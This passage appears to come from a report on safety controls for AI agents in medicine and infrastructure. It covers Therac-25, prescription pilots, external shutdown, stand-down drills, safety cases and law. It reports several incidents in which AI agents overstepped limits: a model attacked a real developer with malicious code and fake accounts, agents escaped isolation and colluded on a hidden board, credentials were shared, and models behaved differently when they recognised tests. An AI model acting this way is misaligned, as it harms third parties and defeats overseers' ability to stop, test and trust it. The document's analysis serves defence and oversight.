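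The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and indicated a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get off the table when the beam hit him again. The room's camera was unplugged and its intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear him. The patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose.

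Operators routinely pressed "P". The machine allowed several retries before it required a full reset, and most malfunctions were harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. During training, the Tyler operator had come to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose almost impossible.

AECL's early fixes each addressed a single cause. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a small switch on the turntable, modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer, but the next overdose came within months. After the Tyler accidents, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the contacts so that operators could not go back and edit. This did not address the cause of the second Yakima accident. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the machine then skipped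 its turntable check.

In 1987 AECL finally added a hardware circuit that measures the radiation and shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit would have limited the overdose whichever bug caused it.

The older Therac-20 provides strong evidence for this design. After the accidents, a physicist found that it also had the fatal Tyler bug. When students made the same editing mistake on it, the hardware interlocks blew fuses and tripped breakers, and nobody received an overdose.

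Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in what engineers ask the software to do, not from coding errors, so better programming alone would not prevent most of them. Three decades later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. An AI agent able to edit that software might disable a backup that looked independent on the wiring diagram.

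### Warnings that clinicians can dismiss

A doctor who orders a drug in a hospital's record system may see a warning about an allergy, an unusual dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can usually give a reason and continue, much as Therac-25 operators could press "P" to proceed.

In a 2006 review of earlier studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues later found that doctors and other prescribers treating outpatients in Massachusetts overrode 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53 per cent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Both studies are old and record systems have changed since, but their results show how weak a safeguard such warnings can be.

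The Massachusetts figures can be roughly compared with the limit for an industrial safety function. Of every 100 alerts, prescribers accepted about 47 and wrongly overrode about 25. If all the accepted alerts were correct, then 72 should have been accepted, and 25 of those failed to prevent the order. That is a failure rate of about 1 in 3, whereas a SIL 1 function may fail no more than 1 time in 10.

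An agent that works through a doctor's account can override these warnings, just as the doctor can. It can also place far more orders than the doctor could and give a plausible reason for each override. A persistent agent might treat a warning as another obstacle, as the agent in the Medicare portal breach treated refusals. The warnings normally appear on a screen, so an agent that sends orders directly from one program to another may never receive them unless the hospital has set up the same checks for that connection.

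Making warnings impossible to override can also be dangerous. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Prescribers gave up the second drug in 57 per cent of cases, against 14 per cent in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

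An agent could have stricter rules than a doctor. The hospital could give it its own account that can never override a warning, and send any blocked order to a clinician who can. This would avoid most of the delays in Strom's trial if the clinician answered quickly. But if the agent sent the clinician hundreds of blocked orders a day, the clinician might start dismissing the warnings too.

### Tests in simulated patient records

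Researchers test medical agents on copies of record systems, where a wrong order harms nobody. *MedAgentBench* (2025) contains 300 tasks, such as looking up a test result or ordering a referral, and the best model in the original tests completed about 70 per cent. That score shows little about prescribing, because only three of the tasks require a medication order. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) notes this shortage and adds 15 more such tasks to study medication errors.

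Newer tests are harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors. An agent has to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write the notes, which takes 27 steps on average. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46 per cent of the tasks. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026, so today's best agents would probably do better.

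GPT-5.5 completed 28 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, its 46 per cent success rate per attempt would have given a figure of about 10 per cent (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46). The agent was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A hospital could limit an agent to the tasks it completes consistently, provided the hospital's patients resemble those in the test.

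The agents rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion, and more often left something out, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. When they failed to carry out an action, the most common reason was that they had written the right order in their notes but never placed it. This could be more dangerous than an obvious failure, because a nurse who read the notes would think the drug had been ordered.

The same agent can also give different orders for the same patient. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports this for two small models of the kind a hospital might run on its own computers to keep records private, and notes that a leading model might not do it. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that talk to patients. Between 56 and 99 per cent of conversations met its standard for clinical safety, depending on the agent, and the leading agents met it in 97 to 99 per cent. The most common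 failure was not giving a crisis line number to somebody who was suicidal.

Adding a safeguard does not always make an agent safer. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) describes agents whose tools had deliberate faults, tested with and without a safeguard. The unsafe outcomes in this table come from tasks in which the patient needed some action:

| Model and type of task | Unsafe outcomes, without and with the safeguard | Tasks completed, without and with the safeguard |
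|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, acting on outside data | 14% and 0% | 71% and 99% |
| Qwen3.5, acting on outside data | 3% and 0% | 66% and 41% |
| Ministral, choosing between courses of action | 34% and 61% | Rose by 23 percentage points |

The safeguard worked very well for GPT-OSS. With Qwen3.5 it prevented a few unsafe outcomes but also stopped much useful work, even when the tools had no faults. Ministral's overall score improved, but its results for patients who needed action got much worse. The tasks were partly artificial, so the percentages would not apply to a real ward. Still, a hospital that checked only the overall score would have approved the Ministral version, and checking only unsafe outcomes would have missed how much useful work Qwen3.5 stopped doing.

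Hospitals also have to consider deliberate attacks, such as false instructions planted in a referral letter. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends matching tests to the agent's degree of autonomy, so an agent that places orders would need much tougher tests than one that drafts summaries.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Utah lets the company Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, a decision that normally requires a licensed prescriber. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

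The agent cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Its original list of about 190 drugs still included some that need care, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets patients ask for a doctor at any point, pharmacists send any renewal back for review, and the state or the company end the agreement at any time. Ending it would not recall prescriptions that patients had already collected.

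Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it has gone. After that, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company samples only 10 per cent of cases.

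The first phase is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. When reviewers find no errors in a sample, the highest plausible error rate is, by a standard rule, about 3 divided by the sample size. If each patient had one renewal and the doctors found no dangerous ones among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. With none among 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24 per cent, or about 1 in 400.

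In the last phase, a dangerous pattern could continue for some time before reviewers notice it. If they check 5 per cent of renewals at random, the agent will have issued an average of 20 dangerous renewals by the time they first see one. If they check 10 per cent, the average is 10. A pharmacist or an injured patient might raise the alarm earlier.

Results from the first five months were fairly good. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. About 22 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests would therefore have had neither doctor's approval. Not all of these would necessarily have harmed the patient, since a doctor may only have wanted another question answered.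 The reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

Doctors thought the agent was too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined on clinical grounds. The company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who now have to wait, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would question. It would make sense to restart the first phase after that change, because the earlier results would come from a different system.

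The pilot's critics object to its risks and to how it began. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The state kept the pilot going, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state removed two drugs from the list.

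Utah has since gone further by allowing AI to write new prescriptions. Nolla Health began offering them on 5 October 2026, limited to eight topical acne treatments. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 weekly, then at least 10 per cent a month. This time the company met the licensing board beforehand, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. It is odd that the riskier pilot came first, since these drugs are much less dangerous than blood thinners.

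### Which software counts as a medical device

Insulin pumps and ventilators are medical devices, so the FDA reviews them before companies can sell them. Software that advises clinicians is often exempt. Under a 2016 law, it can avoid device rules if it shows clinicians the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or makes recommendations to patients. Scheduling and billing programs are also outside the device rules.

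An agent that sends a prescription to a pharmacy does not fit this exemption well, because no clinician reviews the recommendation first. But the FDA has not treated Doctronic's agent as a device. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* repeats an account that the agency said the matter was outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, said of such systems, "maybe you could call them devices".

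A company that changes an insulin algorithm therefore needs an authorised plan or possibly a new FDA review, while the main check on changes to Doctronic's agent is its contract with one state. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds because the two products can do comparable harm. A wrong dose of either insulin or a blood thinner can kill. European law classifies these products differently and adds separate duties for high-risk AI.

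### Halting a useful system

Doctors and regulators have to compare the harm an agent may do with the harm of switching it off. For prescription renewals, halting does less harm if:

*share of renewals that are dangerous × harm from each > share of patients who would miss treatment × harm to each*

Whether halting an agent is safer than letting it run can depend on the fallback. Suppose an agent renews blood thinners for 10,000 patients a month and 0.2 per cent of the renewals are dangerous, which puts 20 patients at risk. If the service stops and 3 per cent of patients can't get their drug elsewhere in time, 300 go without it. If a missed prescription is as harmful as a dangerous one, halting is 15 times worse. But if clinics phone everybody affected and only 0.1 per cent go without, halting puts 10 patients at risk, half as many as letting the agent run.

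Utah does not yet have the numbers for this comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the spring, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. The state's decision to continue was reasonable while a doctor approved every renewal, because halting would have prevented few errors. This argument will be much weaker once most renewals go out unchecked. By then more patients may also depend on the service, which would make it harder to halt.

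A regulator can also restrict a system without suspending it. Utah could put the agent back under advance review, or stop it from handling blood thinners only. A hospital could similarly let an agent keep drafting orders but require a clinician to sign each one. This keeps most of the benefit if enough clinicians are available, so hospitals should work out beforehand how many they would need.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can be dangerous. Doctors often treat dangerously high potassium with insulin, and give glucose alongside it to keep blood sugar from falling too low. If a stop command arrives after the agent has ordered the insulin but before it orders the glucose, a nurse may give the insulin alone. The record system should hold linked orders until all of them are ready, then release them together. A stop would then cancel the whole set and alert a clinician that the patient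 still needs treatment.

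## Cutting off an agent's access and testing that it stops

A hospital's record system can cancel an agent's unfinished orders because they pass through software that the agent doesn't control. Likewise, an organisation needs to be able to cut off the agent itself from outside, whether or not the model stops when told to.

### Why the agent's agreement is not enough

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models' hacking skills on simulated company networks, with internet access enabled and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the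 code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools to find out what would have made the model stop. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary before letting the model continue. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

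With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent. The researchers also note that such instructions would more often come from the user or the developer, and a model may give those more weight than a line in a summary.

Asking an agent whether it would stop is not a useful test either. When the researchers asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Copies of the model that resumed the task with the same summary attacked anyway, and five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often did the same. The researchers think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, which fits how agents persisted in the other incidents of 2026.

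Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that ordering an agent to stop does little if it can keep using its tools. The organisation can disconnect the agent from those tools without relying on the model to comply.

### Shutting an agent down from outside

In the earlier waterworks example, an agent raised the chlorine setting and scheduled extra doses for the night. Suppose it has also started two sub-agents, one to order chemicals and one to write the shift report. Stopping all of this takes five steps.

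| Step | At the waterworks | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the process | Freeze the program that runs the agent, keeping its memory for investigators | The agent sends more commands |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel its passwords and access keys | A restarted copy logs in again |
| End sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Stop both sub-agents and delete the night's doses | The pump adds extra chlorine at 2 a.m. |
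| Return equipment to its fallback | Put the pump under its conventional controller, at the last setting an operator approved | The pump keeps the agent's setting |
| Confirm from independent records | Check the pump's flow meter, the chlorine sensor and the network logs | Staff miss something that is still running |

Engineers have to set up the fallback beforehand, so that the conventional controller takes over the pump as soon as the agent loses its connection. Otherwise, cutting the connection could leave the pump with no controller.

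Revoking an agent's credentials works only if the equipment checks them again. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn about systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored answer. A pump that works this way could keep accepting commands for hours after staff had cancelled the agent's account. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request and using temporary credentials, which expire when the job ends even if nobody remembers to cancel them.

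An agent may also share its credentials. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one of the AISI runs, an agent publicly posted the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents in the same test could use them. Suspending that agent would not have stopped the others from logging in, so staff would also have had to close the account or block the agents' network connection.

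Sub-agents are hard to stop if nobody knows about them, and the agencies acknowledge that operators cannot always see them. The agencies recommend a register of every approved agent and access key. Systems would refuse requests from anything not on the register, and staff would regularly compare it with what is running. The agencies also want a record of which agent delegated work to which, so the waterworks could trace everything its main agent had started.

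To confirm the shutdown, staff need records the agent could not have altered. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and checking their reports against several independent monitoring systems. OpenAI has suggested write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning may not be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A flow meter on a dosing pump would still record how much chlorine an agent released, regardless of its reasoning.

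### The guidance of May 2026

The guidance from ASD's ACSC, dated 1 May 2026, is the joint work of six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States). Several of its recommendations would limit the damage an agent can do before somebody stops it.

An agent should have only the access its task requires and should not be able to change its own permissions. In one example from the guidance, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to an organisation's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

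The agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, under which an agent that is uncertain stops and refers the matter to a person. These defaults are useful but cannot replace an interlock, because an agent can be wrong without being uncertain. They are also safe only if stopping does no harm, which is more often the case for office software than for a ventilator. The guidance does recommend designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail.

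Rollback returns an agent to an earlier version known to behave well. This can undo a bad update, but it can't reverse what the agent has already done, such as adding too much chlorine to water that people have since drunk. The agencies therefore want organisations to classify actions partly by how reversible they are, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because the agent could treat a risky action as routine and carry on.

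The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model, since they may all make the same mistake.

The agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and if everyone did, these rules for high-stakes actions would hardly be needed. The most practical reading is probably that new users should start with low-risk tasks, while organisations that already use agents in critical infrastructure or defence should apply every control in the document. The agencies' conclusion supports this reading, because they recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

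### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI had trouble stopping one of its models in September 2026, after the model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an external chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the company's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

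In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that cuts off a job's access to the model instead of relying on the job to stop itself. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room denies permission and the model produces no more output for the job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

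Thirty-five seconds is too long for some physical systems:

| Situation | Time available | Would a 35-second halt be fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessel that needs its vent valve opened | 2 seconds | No |
| Heater whose flame has gone out | About 4 seconds | No |
| Grid frequency falling to 49 Hz in the worked example | About 5 seconds | No |
| Patient breathing ordinary air whose ventilator has stopped | Under 90 seconds | Only if staff decide within about 50 seconds and ventilation restarts at once |
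| Fuel tank that is overfilling | About 12 minutes | Yes, if somebody decides within about 11 minutes and the valve closes quickly |

The 35 seconds also exclude the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It then gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both stages took the full 30 minutes, the halt would be about 1 per cent of the total time. AISI also took about an hour after its July alert to end the runs and isolate the machines.

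Cutting off the model may not stop everything it has started. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's code keeps running after the model's output ends. This may do little harm in a research cluster, but at a fuel depot the code could be partway through a 20-minute pumping routine.

Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems. The company has other ways to take down the models it serves to customers, but a plant using one of those models would still need its own stop. The plant could put a similar check in a gateway between the agent and the equipment, which would pass on commands only while the agent had permission. With only a few agents, the gateway could check every command and block the next one almost immediately after permission was withdrawn, though the heater would still need its interlock.

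If Control Room fails, it blocks all model output until it is working again. This rule is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly causes delay. In a hospital or on a power grid, one broken server could stop every agent at once, so each piece of equipment would need a fallback that does not depend on that server.

A central stop also cannot halt a model that runs outside it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI continually checks for such models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system to stop a job.

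### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations give agents access to their systems only after the agents pass a stand-down drill. In the drill, staff order an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer reach any systems and has stopped all activity. This is much better than relying on the agent's acknowledgement.

The drill has to cover agents working together. During an internal security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had collaborated for months on a board OpenAI's staff did not know about.

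A drill that cut off any one of those agents might have worked perfectly, but another agent could have continued its work from any notes the first had left on the board.

A large group is also harder to stop completely. If a stop works on each agent 999 times in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 1,200 is:

*0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.30*

There would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one agent kept running. A single switch on a connection all the agents share would avoid this problem, but if that switch failed, none of them would stop. An organisation with many agents probably needs both kinds of stop.

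A realistic drill would begin in the middle of a job, with sub-agents running and another task scheduled for later. Staff would time each stage of the shutdown, try to log in with a cancelled key, and keep watching until the scheduled task should have started. A plant could practise on a simulator first, then on real equipment at a quiet time with people ready to take over. The drill should also test the staff, since OpenAI's September run continued for hours after a reviewer saw the alert.

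### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an organisation runs *n* drills and the agent stops every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The table shows how many clean drills different claims need. Its failure rates are also the boundaries between the safety integrity levels.

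| Claimed failure rate | Clean drills needed | Time at 10 minutes each, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 drills. If engineers fix the cause of the failure, they have changed the system and should start counting again.

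Simulators can run many drills at once, so running 3,000 is practical. But the calculation applies only to the system tested, and a new model can behave very differently. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. GPT-5.5 never tried, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 per cent of samples, and the later GPT-6 Astra tried in 32 per cent. The study measured attacks, not refusals to stop, but an organisation that relied on GPT-5.5's clean record when it upgraded would have been misled.

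The drills also have to resemble real use. OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those that models encounter in practice. Its model for long tasks kept working at barriers where earlier models would have stopped. A ten-minute drill could easily miss behaviour that appears only after hours of work.

Repeating the same drill adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose an organisation runs 100 scenarios 30 times each. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the agent stops, the 3,000 drills provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the rate at which the agent fails to stop is then 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

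A model that recognises a drill may behave better than it would in real use. If it always stops when it recognises one, only the other drills provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour:

*drills that count = drills run × share that the model does not recognise*

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 drills, only the other 300 count and the upper bound is 1 in 100. If it recognises 99 per cent, only 30 count and the upper bound rises to 1 in 10.

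Models may be especially likely to recognise shutdown tests as tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this earlier model considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown.

It is also hard to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of samples. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have given it the idea, but it could also have recognised the test earlier without mentioning it.

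Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but showed much more awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the lower rate of attacks to better alignment.

A model might also behave worse in a test if it thinks that nobody real can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers still recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously, because in the July incident Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated.

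An external shutdown avoids much of this difficulty because staff can test it without a model. They can replace the agent with a simple program that ignores every stop message and keeps trying all the agent's keys and connections. If the gateway blocks this program in 3,000 varied drills, the result does not depend on whether a model would have recognised the drills as tests. The result also remains useful if the model changes, as long as the gateway and the agent's access stay the same.

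A simple program won't find every way around the gateway, so capable models should attack it as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape its research systems or contact agents they should be isolated from. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly.

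### Safety cases

Drills provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an agent that runs the pumps at a fuel depot, the main claim might be that it will not overfill a tank. That claim depends on several others, each with its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The automatic trip closes the valve in time | Regular tests of the sensor, logic and valve |
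| The agent cannot alter the trip | An inspection of the network and the agent's accounts |
| Staff can cut the agent off | Stand-down drills, including some with a program that never obeys |
| An operator can take over | Timed exercises with the agent switched off |

A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim. None of the claims assumes that the model will behave well, so most of the argument would still hold after the model is upgraded, although a more capable model might find a route that the inspection missed.

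Developers' own safety cases depend more on the model. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. According to the Indian Express, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument in numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

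METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

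METR (2025) agreed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because its capabilities were limited. In its March review of a report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment results. The argument from limited capability becomes weaker as models improve, whereas a relief valve protects a vessel just as well after the plant upgrades its agent. The argument is also of little use to a fuel depot, because an agent far too limited to cause a global catastrophe can still overfill a tank.

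## What the law requires

Engineers can build and test an external shutdown without being legally required to, but an operator trying to cut costs may leave it out. The laws that might prevent this can be compared by whether they require a way to stop the AI, whether stopping it must leave the equipment in a safe state, whether anybody must test the shutdown, and who is responsible for the harm if it fails. European machinery law is the most specific on stopping and safe states. Laws written for AI are usually vaguer, and the most important of them does not yet apply to infrastructure.

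### Montana's Right to Compute Act

In 2025 Montana came close to requiring an off switch for AI in infrastructure. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covered any critical facility that an AI system controlled wholly or partly. The deployer, the organisation using the AI, would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have had to consider the disruption to infrastructure in any full shutdown, test a policy for running the facility without the AI, and review that policy every year.

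This draft resembled California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Montana's draft avoided this problem by placing the duty on whoever ran the facility. Its weakness was that it did not define a "reasonable" time. Twelve minutes might be reasonable at the fuel tank, but no person could take over a burner within four seconds.

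The governor signed a much weaker version on 16 April 2025. In the Montana Legislature's final text, the deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system that is reasonable". The policy must take into account a recognised framework for managing AI risk, but it need not include a shutdown, a fallback or a test. Because the policy can come after deployment, an agent could be running a power station before anyone has written down how to stop the agent. The act also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", probably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, and Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeats it.

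The final act also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision", which the act does not define, or is a substantial factor in one. It exempts tools that use natural language to inform users, make recommendations or generate content, if they have a policy against unlawful content. A language-model agent that opens valves probably does not qualify, but its owner could argue that it does.

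There is little public explanation for the change. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) quotes the sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, as saying that most states are "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and treating business unfairly. That argument applies to AI regulation in general and does not explain why the shutdown duty was removed while a paperwork duty stayed. Supporters could have argued that utilities already follow federal safety rules, or that the deadline was too vague to enforce, though a clearer deadline would have solved that problem.

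The amendment may also make a later shutdown law harder to defend in court. Under the act, Montana can restrict the lawful use of computers only for a "compelling government interest". The first draft listed returning an AI-controlled facility to human control as an example of such an interest. The final version mentions only requiring the facility to develop a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still accept a shutdown requirement, but the state can no longer make the easiest argument, that the act itself names a return to human control as a compelling interest.

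### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the provider of an AI system classified as high-risk must enable the people overseeing it to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The procedure must let the system come to a halt in a safe state.

Several qualifications weaken this requirement. Providers must enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate" and build oversight measures into the system only when technically feasible. They can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Since the article refers to intervening *or* interrupting, a provider might argue that a way to adjust the AI's behaviour is enough.

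The article also leaves unclear whether the equipment an AI system controls has to be safe after a stop, or only the system itself. Read literally, it requires the AI system to halt in a safe state, and an agent at a waterworks could do that while the dosing pump kept adding too much chlorine. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health and safety, which supports a broader reading that includes the pump. Under that reading, the provider would probably have to tell the waterworks to install a conventional controller that takes over when the agent stops.

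Another article requires providers to test that their systems meet the act's requirements before selling them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The act requires a plant to hold regular stand-down drills only if the instructions call for them. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher.

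### Which systems count as high-risk

For infrastructure, the act covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil depots and chemical plants are not on this list.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would narrow the category further to AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, excluding systems that only improve efficiency or cut costs. The draft also covers only operators that their governments have formally identified as critical, so a small waterworks without that status could use the same agent without being subject to these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects authorities to treat them as a benchmark.

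This fits AI agents poorly, because companies usually buy agents to run equipment more efficiently. The controllers at Aramco's gas plant save steam and electricity, so a similar system in Europe might count as optimisation. An AI fire alarm in a data centre, by contrast, would be high-risk. The draft therefore covers AI used as an interlock more clearly than AI that needs one because it can make mistakes.

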